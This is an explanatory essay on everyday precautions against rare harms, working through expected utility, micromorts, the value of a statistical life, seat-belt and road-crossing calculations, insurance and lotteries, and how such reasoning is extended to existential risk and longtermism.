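# Everyday precautions against rare disasters, and what they show about small probabilities and high stakes

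## What a small-probability precaution is

A small-probability precaution is an act that always takes a little time, effort or money and lowers an already small chance of a severe loss. Examples include looking both ways before crossing a road, fastening a seat belt, wearing a cycle helmet and insuring a house against fire. Economists and psychologists study such acts because people take some precautions and skip others in ways that no single rule easily explains. Some philosophers argue that anyone who accepts these precautions in daily life should reason in much the same way about disasters that could kill everybody.

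A person stops at the kerb of an empty road and looks both ways before crossing, which takes about a second. No car is coming, so looking makes no difference, as is the case almost every time the person does it. A lottery ticket is similar in that it has a small, certain price, almost always pays nothing and occasionally pays a great deal. Yet many people who consider lottery tickets a waste of money consider looking both ways sensible. Whether those two opinions are consistent depends on the numbers, and discussing the numbers requires some terms.

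### Probability, value and utility

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is. A fair die, for example, has a probability of one in six of landing on four. Theorists disagree about whether such a number measures a person's degree of confidence, an objective chance, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. The mathematics of choice works with any of these, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. For a person at the kerb, the two confidence readings are the natural ones, because a car either is or isn't just behind the bend, and "one in a thousand" describes the person's information about it.

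Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the simple example of a ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. Each ticket pays either £300 or nothing, but the average payout over many draws is about £3. By that measure, the ticket is worth buying at £2 but not at £4.

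But money is a poor measure of how much an outcome matters, so theorists usually work with utility, a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, so a rich man does well to buy it for 9,000, but a pauper does not, because losing 9,000 ducats would hurt him far more than the extra winnings would help.

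Putting utility in the place of value gives expected utility. For an act $A$ it is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of an outcome if the person chooses $A$, and $U(o)$ is that outcome's utility. Expected utility theory tells people to choose the act with the highest total.

The encyclopedia gives the example of an umbrella. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6. Someone who takes the umbrella stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, an outcome with a utility of 5. Someone who leaves it at home either gets wet (utility 0) or walks dry and unburdened (utility 10), for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking the umbrella is better. If the utilities are instead 2 for getting wet, 4 for staying dry with the umbrella and 8 for staying dry without it, the order of preference is the same, but taking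 the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The precaution can therefore be right for one person and wrong for another who faces the same chance of rain and ranks the outcomes in the same order, because the choice also depends on how much worse the bad outcome is.

The formula treats a one-in-a-million chance the same way it treats a 60% chance of rain. Some critics think that is a mistake, at least at the extremes. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

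A micromort is a unit of risk equal to a one-in-a-million chance of death, roughly the chance that twenty tossed coins all come down heads. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, proposed it. He wrote in 1989 that many people seem to regard anything below 1 in 100 as too small to worry about (quoted by Portable Press). Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, put a general anaesthetic at 10 micromorts, about the same as 60 miles on a motorbike. Running a marathon carries a risk of seven micromorts, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. Accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes killed 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales in 2008, or about one micromort per person per day. Spiegelhalter and Pearson call this a daily ration that people do not unduly worry about.

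They also picture each micromort as a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, where the holder of the winning number dies. This reverses the comparison with lotteries, since a ticket is now something to avoid. Crossing the road gives the walker a small fraction of a ticket, and looking both ways reduces that fraction.

### The size of a risk and the difference a precaution makes

Risk reduction is the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of a loss, as distinct from the size of the original risk. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, put the risk of dying at one in a million for every 500 miles driven or 35 miles cycled, and they suppose for the sake of argument that a seat belt cuts the chance of a fatal accident by a third. On those figures, a 500-mile drive carries a risk of one micromort, and wearing a seat belt reduces it by a third of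 a micromort.

Only the reduction belongs in the case for the belt. Write $p$ for the probability of the loss without the precaution, $q$ for the probability with it, $L$ for how bad the loss would be and $c$ for the cost of the precaution in the same units. The precaution passes the test of expected value when

$$(p - q) \times L > c.$$

The size of the risk, $p$, limits how much a precaution can reduce it, but we can infer little else about the reduction from $p$. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. The risk reduction is therefore one in two million. A different scheme might reduce a one-in-ten risk by the same amount. That would be a tiny fraction of the risk, but if the loss were equally bad, the formula would value the two schemes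 equally.

People who argue about large risks often confuse the probability of a disaster with the probability that a precaution will prevent it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, objects to one argument that does this. A Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger promises so vast a reward that expected value favours paying him, although he is almost certainly lying. Some defenders of AI safety work say they aren't falling for such a mugging because p(doom), slang for the probability that artificial intelligence brings about a catastrophe, is high. Thornley gives a counterexample on a forum page headed *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*. God will flip a coin at the end of time, and on tails everybody goes to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer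 is still absurd because handing over the wallet almost certainly won't make any difference. Thornley adds that an individual's chance of averting an AI disaster is much better than that, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

### From seat belts to catastrophes

The argument that leads from the kerb to the end of the world has three premises.

1. Everyday small-probability precautions are reasonable.
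2. They are reasonable because the stakes multiplied by the risk reduction exceed the cost.
3. The same reasoning holds when both the stakes and the costs are far larger.

C: Therefore, a very costly precaution against a very large disaster is reasonable whenever the stakes multiplied by the risk reduction exceed the cost.

People usually draw this conclusion about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls such risks "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) quotes this phrase before attacking him. The conclusion often accompanies longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in choosing what to do now. Both versions of longtermism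 have defenders. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe the milder version, which holds that a good influence on the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend the stronger version, which holds that impact on the far future (they suggest everything from about a century on) is the most important feature of what people do today.

*Book Review The Precipice*, a review of Ord's book, makes an informal version of the argument, likening taking existential risk very seriously to deciding not to ride a motorcycle. Greaves and MacAskill use helmets and seat belts more carefully and for a narrower purpose, to answer the worry that longtermism asks people to chase tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. They point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death on the road. They argue that a society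 can do better than that, and suggest, as a lower bound, a one-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. This compares a driver's total risk with the reduction in risk from a society's spending. Comparing reductions in both cases strengthens their argument, because a seat belt removes only a third of the driver's one-in-a-million risk. Lewis (2022), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, draws a similar line at one in a million, because people routinely act against risks of about that size and regard doing so as ordinary prudence.

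These are claims about which probabilities are large enough to act on. The argument with three premises also requires that the stakes and the cost can scale up without anything else changing. A pedestrian knows what a collision would put at risk, but the value of humanity's future depends on how long it lasts and how many people live in it, and nobody knows either. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* says that preparing for a bad outcome with a less than even chance of happening is just "foresight" and "common sense", and that a 10% chance of extinction is a perfectly normal probability. A commenter agrees that anyone should care about a 10% chance of extinction, but replies that critics of longtermism are worried about a different small probability, that of the future containing septillions of people at all.

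### What might make the everyday case reasonable

Hardly anyone disputes that looking both ways before crossing a road is reasonable. The argument's explanation of why it is reasonable is more open to question. People don't multiply the stakes by the reduction in risk before they look, and several other features of the situation could explain why looking makes sense. Only some of those features would also apply to existential risk.

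The argument works only if the product itself explains why people take these precautions. The product can account for where people stop as well as where they start. Drivers wear belts but not crash helmets, and a difference in burden and benefit would explain that. The product can also be used to judge a precaution at any probability. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech about AI risk, Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million and says the belt is still worth wearing. He gives no source, and the number looks too low, since at Greaves and MacAskill's rate a five-mile drive carries that much risk of death, and serious crashes outnumber fatal ones. A higher figure would strengthen his case for wearing the belt.

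Another possible difference is repetition, since people cross many roads and take many car journeys, while human extinction happens at most once. Defenders of expected utility theory sometimes argue that following it is a profitable policy in the long run, and a lifetime of crossings or car journeys comes fairly close to a long run. The 2025 forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses repetition to argue against Greaves and MacAskill. It puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, much higher than the risk on a single trip, and suggests that people may buckle up out of a general commitment to lowering that lifetime risk rather than a fresh calculation about each trip.

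The same essay stresses that wearing a seat belt takes very little effort, which makes the choice more like picking a free lottery ticket up off the ground than redirecting a charity's budget. A commenter on Thornley's post asks how large the difference in probability must be to justify giving a whole career to a cause, rather than the minimal effort that goes into seat belts and insurance. In the formula, a larger sacrifice just means that the other side must be larger too. But if the small sacrifice is the real explanation, people accept long odds only when they have little to lose.

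Everyday risks also have measured odds. Governments count road deaths every year, and the micromort figures are based on counts like these, though Spiegelhalter and Pearson warn that the figures are population averages, not anyone's personal risk. For existential risks there is much less to count. The Washington Legal Foundation piece accepts that a forecast of the Sun engulfing the Earth in billions of years may be respectable, but says that someone who announces a one-in-six chance that the world will soon end has no idea what he is talking about. Greaves and MacAskill's one in 100,000 is likewise a judgement about what it is plausible to believe, made without a record of past cases to base it on.

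People can easily picture a driver failing to stop and hitting someone, and that image may make them check the road before they have thought about probability at all. The far future is harder to picture. Greaves and colleagues concede that the size of humanity's potential is hard to grasp and that people are not used to thinking on such timescales. Writers on the subject tend to borrow images from elsewhere, as Ord does with the Cuban Missile Crisis and his reviewer does with the motorcycle.

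Finally, the person at the kerb may simply be following a habit a parent taught them in early childhood. Habit and law account for a good deal of everyday caution, and both can be sensible for a whole population even where a single act of obedience achieves almost nothing. Greaves and MacAskill estimate in a footnote that wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they grant that this may not be why people wear one on short journeys. A driver may instead want to avoid a fine, or may put the belt on without thinking.

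## The sum behind one crossing and a lifetime of crossings

Dividing both sides of the expected-value test by the risk reduction, $p - q$, puts it in a handier form. A precaution that costs $c$ is worth taking when the loss, $L$, is large enough that

$$L > \frac{c}{p - q}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even loss, the smallest loss that would justify the precaution. If a precaution costs a penny and removes a one-in-a-million chance of some injury, the break-even loss is £10,000. Whether the precaution is worth taking then depends on whether someone would rather pay £10,000 or suffer the injury. They can decide that without putting an exact price on the injury, which would be harder.

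Looking both ways takes time, so the sum must also include a price for time. Governments already use one, because rules that make travel safer sometimes make it slower, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* points out. A convenient round figure is £18 an hour, or half a penny a second. For American sums, $18 an hour is half a cent a second. Anyone whose time is worth twice as much can double the costs.

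### What a small risk of death is worth

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. Suppose 100,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying at work this year for $142 more pay. Together they receive an extra $14.2 million, and on average one more of them dies, so economists would put the value of a statistical life among these workers at $14.2 million. This figure applies only to small changes in risk. People would want far more money per unit of risk as death became likely, and hardly anyone would agree to certain death for $14.2 million.

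The example uses the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The method dates from 2013, and the department adjusts the result for inflation and growth in real incomes. At $14.2 million, avoiding one micromort is worth $14.20.

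Economists get such figures from behaviour or from surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety matters in many private decisions, including which job to take and which product to buy. Researchers can therefore compare the pay in dangerous and safe jobs, or the prices of safer and less safe goods. In surveys, they ask people what they would pay for a given cut in risk.

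Britain's official values for road casualties combine a "human cost", lost output and medical costs. According to Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs*, the human cost covers pain, grief and suffering and, for a death, the enjoyment of life that the person loses. Economists estimate it from willingness to pay. For a death at 2012 prices, the Department for Transport put the human cost at £1.12 million, lost output at £586,000 and medical costs at about £1,000. Transport Scotland's *Table 9a Cost per casualty by severity for GB* gives totals at 2017 prices of £1,897,129 for a death, £213,184 for a serious injury and £16,434 for a slight one. In Transport Scotland's *Table 10*, the average fatal collision in Scotland costs £2,597,781 at 2023 prices. That figure includes everyone hurt in the collision, damage to vehicles and police costs, so the value of one death must be somewhat lower.

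The American figure for 2017 was $10.2 million, roughly four times the British one at the exchange rate of the time. Americans earn more than Britons, but not four times as much, so much of the gap must come from differences in method. The range is wide even within one method. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million and told analysts to try $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well.

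Critics object that comparing wages only works if workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. If a roofer doesn't know how often roofers fall, his wage doesn't show how much he values safety, and if he has no other offers, he may accept very little for a risk he hates. Surveys avoid this problem, but people don't have to pay what they say they would pay. Another objection is about fairness. Rich people will pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk, so applying these values strictly would favour safer roads in rich districts. Governments mostly avoid this by using one value for everyone, though they don't always agree that everyone should count the same. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began to value a child's life at twice an adult's, and in February 2026 it dropped the practice, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

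The argument from everyday precautions has a further limit. When economists infer the value of a statistical life from people's choices, applying that value to another choice only tests whether the choices are consistent. If a person takes risks at work as though a micromort were worth $14 and crosses the road as though it were worth two cents, those choices are inconsistent, but the sum doesn't show which one to change.

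### One look at the kerb

Lewis, who suggested one in a million as a conservative line for ordinary prudence, also made a rough estimate for crossing the road. He starts from about 2,000 injuries a year in the UK, a population of about 70 million and one crossing per person per day:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{70{,}000{,}000 \times 365} \approx 0.08 \text{ per million crossings.}$$

He then supposes that not looking multiplies the risk by 100, which gives about 8 serious injuries per million crossings. Looking therefore reduces the risk by about 7.9 per million. If a one-second look costs half a penny, the break-even loss per injury is 0.5p divided by 7.9 per million, or about £630.

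A serious injury is clearly worse than losing £630. At the British value of £213,184 for a serious injury, the look is worth about £1.69, some 340 times the value of the time it takes. On these figures, a person could look for more than five minutes and still benefit overall, if the only alternative were not to look at all.

A second look can only reduce the risk left after the first, which is 0.08 per million on Lewis's figures. Removing all of that risk would be worth under 2p, or a little over three seconds of the pedestrian's time. So the same calculation that strongly justifies a glance does not justify standing at the kerb for a minute, checking repeatedly.

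Lewis offers his numbers as a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and his count of 2,000 injuries is too low. In 2022, the year he wrote, 5,872 pedestrians suffered serious injuries in Great Britain and 385 died, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025). For 2025, the road safety charity Brake reports 5,958 serious injuries and 364 deaths. The cycling news site road.cc (2026) reports 19,978 pedestrian casualties that year, including slight injuries. Lewis's figure is therefore about a third of the serious injuries and a tenth of all injuries. The true numbers are higher still, because many survivors never report the collision to the police.

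One crossing a day is probably also too low. The Department for Transport estimates that people in Great Britain walked 15.19 billion miles in 2024, or about 0.6 miles per person per day, and most people who walk that far will cross more than one road. If the average is three crossings a day, this error almost exactly cancels the one in the injury count, and the answer returns to about 8 per million.

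The hundredfold risk is the weakest input, since Lewis gives no source for it. Police records allow a partial check. Where officers recorded a contributing factor between 2020 and 2024, they listed "ineffective observation" for 67% of pedestrians in fatal or serious collisions. If people fail to look properly at one crossing in 50, then 2% of crossings produce two-thirds of the casualties, and a careless crossing is about 100 times as dangerous as a careful one, as Lewis guessed. If people fail to look at one crossing in ten, the ratio is only about 18. We can't tell from the police data which ratio is right. Officers choose these factors quickly, often without much investigation, and "ineffective observation" presumably includes people who looked but missed the car.

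The same calculation shows that Lewis misuses his ratio slightly. He multiplies the average risk by 100, but the average already includes the people who didn't look. If careless crossings make up 2% of the total and cause two-thirds of the casualties, they are about 33 times as dangerous as the average crossing, so multiplying by 100 overstates their risk about threefold.

| Assumptions | Serious injuries per million crossings without looking | Break-even loss for a one-second look |
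|---|---|---|
| Lewis's inputs | 8 | £630 |
| Official 2025 count of serious injuries, one crossing a day | 23 | £220 |
| Official count, three crossings a day | 8 | £640 |
| Official count, three crossings a day, careless crossings separated from the average | 2.6 | £1,900 |

The break-even loss varies almost ninefold, but every value is far below the harm of a serious injury, so it's hard to find believable inputs on which looking both ways isn't worthwhile. Counting deaths raises the value of looking by about half, because about one pedestrian dies for every 16 who are seriously injured, and Britain values a death at about nine times a serious injury.

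### One mile with a seat belt

A seat belt on a very short drive is a much closer case. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that wearing one on a one-mile drive cuts the risk of death by one in a billion, and British data roughly agree. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives 2.7 deaths of car occupants per billion vehicle miles in 2024, and about three-quarters of those who died were wearing belts. Nearly everyone in a British car wears one, so there are roughly two deaths per billion miles travelled with a belt. If belts remove a third of the risk, there would be three without them, a difference of one in a billion. This is slightly too high for any one person, since many cars carry more than one. Also, in about half of cases, police don't know whether the person was wearing a belt.

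At the American value of life, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of death is worth 1.4 cents. Fastening the seat belt takes about two seconds, or one cent's worth of time, so the benefit only just exceeds the cost. If death were the only thing at stake, someone whose time is worth more than about $26 an hour would do better to leave the belt off. One in a billion is also a rounded figure. Greaves and MacAskill's rate for a 500-mile drive works out at two-thirds of a billionth per mile, which makes the reduction worth 0.95 cents, almost exactly the cost.

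At the British value of £1.9 million, the same reduction is worth 0.19p, about a fifth of the 1p cost, so wearing the belt fails the cost-benefit test. For the same one-mile trip, with the same car, road and belt, the test gives the opposite result on the other side of the Atlantic because the official value of preventing a death is higher there.

Counting serious injuries nearly triples the benefit of wearing a belt, if belts prevent them in the same proportion as deaths. By Brake's figures, about 17 car occupants were seriously injured in 2025 for every one who died. Britain values a serious injury at about a ninth of a death, so together the serious injuries count for nearly twice as much as the deaths. On the American value, the benefit becomes about 4 cents, well above the cost of one cent. On the British value, it becomes 0.55p. Adding slight injuries, of which there are about 85 for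 every death, raises this to around 0.7p, still less than a penny. Even if one death is valued at £2.6 million, the figure for a whole fatal collision in Scotland, the total reaches only 0.95p.

Assuming that belts prevent injuries and deaths in equal proportion simplifies the sum. A belt might do less against slight injuries, since it can bruise the person it restrains. In the belt's favor, a driver can often fasten it while doing something else, and an unbelted passenger can injure other people in the car. The margin is so thin that any of these could change the result.

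Fastening the belt takes two seconds however long the journey is, but the benefit grows with each mile. On the British figures, with injuries included, the benefit equals the value of those two seconds at about a mile and a half, and is several times that value on an ordinary ten-mile journey.

### Fifty years of crossings

Risks that are tiny on each occasion can add up to something large. If the probability of injury at one crossing is $p$, the probability of getting across unhurt is $1 - p$. The probability of getting across unhurt twice is $(1-p) \times (1-p)$, and for $n$ crossings it is $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one injury is whatever remains:

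$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

One crossing a day for 50 years makes 18,250 crossings. At Lewis's 8 per million, someone who never looks has a 13.6% chance of at least one serious injury over those years, while someone who always looks has about a one-in-700 chance. Multiplying 8 per million by 18,250 gives a slightly higher figure, 14.6%, because it gives the expected number of injuries, and a few people would have more than one.

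Correcting the count of injuries raises the 14% to about 35%, and separating careless crossings from the average then lowers it to about 13%. The number of crossings per day doesn't change the lifetime total, because if people cross three times as often, each crossing must be a third as dangerous to produce the same number of injuries in the country.

The formula assumes that every crossing carries the same risk and that the risks are independent, but neither assumption is quite true. People aged 60 and over made up half of the pedestrians who died in 2025, so the risk of death from a careless crossing probably rises with age. Someone who has been hit by a car would also probably start looking before crossing, which would lower the risk of later crossings.

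### What repetition adds, and what it leaves alone

Repeating the precaution multiplies its cost and its benefit by the same number. Looking before 18,250 crossings takes about five hours, worth £91, and at the British value it prevents about £30,800 worth of serious injury. The benefit is about 340 times the cost, the same ratio as for a single look. So the 14% chance of serious injury over a lifetime is no better a reason to look than the 8 in a million chance at one crossing, though it seems much better.

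The economist Paul Samuelson made a stronger version of this point in *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963). He had offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague turned it down because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would happily take 100 such bets. A hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall is well under one in a thousand.

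Samuelson showed that an expected utility maximiser can't consistently hold both positions if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Suppose he has played 99 times and can choose whether to play once more. He refuses, because this is a single bet, so a series of 99 is better for him than a series of 100. The 99th is also a single bet he would refuse, so 98 is better than 99. The same reasoning applies to every earlier bet, so he should refuse the whole series.

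The condition about wealth is strong, and a person could escape the argument by refusing the bet now but being willing to take it after a few wins. Some people also reject expected utility theory and care directly about how likely they are to end up behind. But the lesson holds fairly well for precautions, because spending a second on one look hardly changes anyone's wealth. If a look weren't worth a second at one crossing, 18,250 looks wouldn't be worth five hours. This also counts against the lifetime-risk explanation of seat belts in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. A lifetime risk can't justify the habit unless the trips that make it up, taken on average, justify it too, though drivers may well think in terms of lifetime risk. The opposite mistake, dividing a risk into pieces so small that each seems ignorable, causes trouble for any rule that ignores small probabilities.

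Repetition does make a precaution more worthwhile when some of the money or effort is spent only once. A cycle helmet costs the same whether its owner rides once or a thousand times, so a person might sensibly refuse to buy one for a single ride but buy one for a daily commute. The same is true of habits, because a child who has learned to look for traffic before stepping off the kerb doesn't need to be taught again.

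Even a lifetime of wearing a seat belt probably won't save a particular driver's life. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year for 50 years travels half a million miles. If a belt lowers the risk of death by one in a billion per mile, wearing it all that time saves about one such driver in 2,000. It makes no difference to whether the rest die on the road, though it may save some of them from injury. The essay uses a much higher lifetime risk of dying in a crash, one in 100, but cutting that by a third would still save only about one driver in 300.

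Belts are nearly certain to save lives only when many people wear them. Among a million of these drivers, belts would prevent about 500 deaths, and if the crashes are independent, the number will nearly always fall between about 450 and 550. Samuelson made a related observation about insurance companies, which make risk bearable by dividing it among many people. A person who simply takes more bets, by contrast, faces a wider range of total gains and losses. A transport department can therefore be almost sure that belts will save lives, even though each driver has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved by one.

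### Why a rule can beat a fresh decision

Many roads are empty, and skipping the look on exactly those roads would save time without adding risk. But a person looks to find out whether the road is empty, so they don't yet know this when deciding whether to look. That makes it hard to decide at each crossing, even if the sum has to come out right for crossings taken one at a time, or at least on average.

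A person might still try to guess whether they need to look from the quiet, the hour and the kind of street. Suppose guessing takes half a second and lets them skip the look at nine crossings in ten. The skipped looks save 0.45p per crossing on average and the guessing costs 0.25p, which leaves a gain of 0.2p. The look protects against £1.69 worth of serious injury, so the gain disappears if the guesses miss more than about one part in 850 of that danger. The person would have to catch nearly 99.9% of it, which would be hard to do in half a second without a view of the road.

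Mistakes also tend to come at bad moments. In serious or fatal collisions where police noted a factor, they recorded carelessness or hurry for 22% of pedestrians and alcohol for 13%. A tired or drunk person is worse both at crossing and at judging which crossings need care. Seat belt use shows a similar pattern. In 2024, 17% of the car occupants who died in the daytime were not wearing belts, compared with 39% of those who died between 8pm and 6am. Different people drive at night, so this doesn't prove that the same driver becomes careless after dark, but it does suggest that people don't closely match their belt use to the danger.

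A standing rule avoids most of this. Someone who always buckles up spends two seconds on a one-mile trip where it may not be worth it, but never has to estimate the distance, think about the traffic or wonder whether they'll change their mind and drive further. When the rule is wrong, it wastes at most a penny's worth of time, and they'll still buckle up out of habit on a night when their judgement is poor.

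One objection is that a rational person should break the rule whenever they know it doesn't apply, and that seems right. A driver moving a car two metres along a private drive can leave the seat belt off, and nobody needs to look both ways in a street closed to traffic. Rules work best where the precaution takes little effort, the exceptions are hard to spot and a mistake does serious harm. Where the exceptions are obvious, people can build them into the rule.

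### Precautions that fail, and precautions that people undo

Many possible precautions are worth less than the time they take. Suppose a pedestrian could remove all the risk that remains after looking by walking half a mile further to a footbridge. On Lewis's figures, with deaths included, that remaining risk is worth less than 3p, while the ten minutes the walk takes are worth £3. The detour may not be safer anyway. Pedestrians suffer 24 deaths and 385 serious injuries per billion miles walked, and half a mile at that rate carries about 6p worth of risk. Walking along a pavement must be safer than that average, which includes crossings, but a detour with another road to cross could easily add more risk than it removes.

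Crash helmets for car occupants probably fail as well. Suppose a helmet removed a tenth of the risk of death and serious injury on a ten-mile drive. At American valuations of those risks, that would be worth about 11 cents. Most drivers would pay more than that to avoid half an hour in a hot helmet that makes it harder to hear, and the helmet itself also costs money.

Public safety rules can fail in the same way. At American values, a lower speed limit that delays travellers but prevents deaths breaks even at about 789,000 hours of delay for each death prevented. That is 90 years, roughly a lifetime. At the British value for a death, the break-even point is only about 12 years, so British analysts should reject some limits that American analysts would approve. Lewis accepts that some existing precautions may fail, and that slightly laxer airline safety might save enough money to justify an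 extra disaster or two each year. If such a precaution is a waste, he argues, that is because it costs more than its expected benefit is worth, not because the probability of disaster is too small to consider.

A precaution may also reduce risk less than an engineer would predict, because people respond to feeling safer. If a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, some drivers may choose to go faster. Economists call this offsetting behaviour. The sum should therefore use the risk reduction that remains after people have adjusted their behaviour.

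The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that offsetting had cancelled the benefit of the safety equipment the US government began requiring in cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies had predicted a substantial fall in deaths, but Peltzman compared the death rate with the rate projected from earlier trends and found it no lower overall. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were dying, as would happen if better-protected drivers drove faster and put people on foot at greater risk.

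A later study of seat-belt laws across the United States found much less offsetting. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted its abstract in *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior* (Schneier, 2008) and contrasted it with the theory that people made safer will drive more recklessly until the danger returns to its old level. The researchers used data on how many people actually wore belts, and allowed for the possibility that danger on the roads might itself affect belt use. They found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by significantly less than the official estimate, and found no significant support for the idea that belts encourage careless driving.

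The result is good evidence against complete offsetting, which would have kept total deaths from falling, but weaker evidence against a small amount. A study can fail to find a significant effect even when a modest one exists. A reader of Schneier's post also objected that deaths are a poor measure of how people drive. A belted driver who takes corners a little faster may have more minor crashes without killing anyone.

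Other people's behavior can also offset a precaution's benefit. Another reader described measurements by a researcher at Bath University, which implied that drivers passed closer to a cyclist wearing a helmet. The report is second-hand, but if the effect is real, a helmet could benefit its wearer less than a laboratory test would predict, even if the wearer rides as before.

If a seat belt removes a third of a driver's risk of death, the driver would have to have 50% more potentially fatal crashes to cancel the benefit. A smaller increase could still mean the belt does more harm than good overall, because pedestrians share the extra danger and get none of the protection. Offsetting is much less of a problem when pedestrians look before crossing. They may use what they see to step into smaller gaps in the traffic, but if Lewis's hundredfold ratio is anywhere near right, they would have to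 become extremely reckless before they were no safer than if they crossed without looking.

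## Why people buy insurance and lottery tickets

The benefit of looking both ways before crossing a road far outweighs the effort, but the average buyer loses money on insurance and lottery tickets. Premiums have to cover an insurer's staff, offices and profit as well as claims, so the average customer pays in more than they get back. *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2023) reports that American state lotteries returned 60% of the $87 billion people spent on tickets in 2019. The two big multi-state games, Mega Millions and Powerball, are worse value. A $2 ticket for either wins about 60 cents on average, and the chance of the jackpot is about one in 300 million. Americans now spend more than $100 billion a year on lottery tickets, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Do People Play the Lottery*.

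Insurance also differs from a seat belt in that it doesn't reduce physical harm. An insured house is about as likely to burn down as an uninsured one, but the fire is less likely to ruin the owner financially.

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, paying to avoid a small chance of a large financial loss and to gain a small chance of a large prize. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations, only some of which would make the purchases sensible.

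### Diminishing utility

Daniel Bernoulli thought a poor man should turn down a lottery ticket that a rich man should buy. He proposed that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. An extra £20,000 therefore adds as much utility for someone with £20,000 as an extra £200,000 does for someone with £200,000.

Suppose a person has £250,000, of which £200,000 is a house with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is £200. The highest premium worth paying, $c$, is the one that leaves expected utility the same with and without the policy:

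$$\ln(250{,}000 - c) = 0.999 \ln(250{,}000) + 0.001 \ln(50{,}000)$$

$$c = 250{,}000 \times (1 - 0.2^{0.001}) \approx 402.$$

The owner should therefore pay up to £402, twice the expected loss. An insurer could charge £300, keep £100 on average after claims, and still leave the owner better off. The owner would hardly miss the premium but would badly need some of the money lost in a fire.

The same calculation shows when insurance is a bad buy. Someone with £2.5 million who faces the same risk should pay no more than £208, so the £300 policy isn't worth buying. Insuring against a small loss may not be worthwhile either. If the person with £250,000 has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a £500 phone, cover is worth about £50.05 to them, only 5p more than the expected loss of £50, so almost any mark-up makes it a waste of money.

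The encyclopedia entry *Prospect theory* describes households that paid about $100 a year extra for a $500 deductible, the part of a claim the customer has to pay. If the alternative was a $1,000 deductible, the extra $100 bought at most $500 of cover, so a household would need to claim once every five years to break even. The entry describes the chance of a claim as extremely low. Diminishing utility can't explain the purchase unless $500 is a large part of what the household owns.

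Logarithmic utility does even worse at explaining lottery tickets. A 1-in-1,000 chance of winning £200,000 is worth £200 on average, but with logarithmic utility the owner of the house should pay at most £147 for it, because going from £250,000 to £450,000 adds much less utility than going down to £50,000 takes away. The problem is worse for real jackpots, which are far larger. To someone with $250,000, a $100 million jackpot adds only as much utility as $1.5 million would if every extra dollar added as much as the first. A one-in-300-million chance of winning it is then worth half a cent.

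Anyone who values each extra pound less than the one before will turn down every fair bet, whatever the odds and stakes. They will also turn down lottery tickets, which are much worse than fair bets.

### Friedman and Savage's repair

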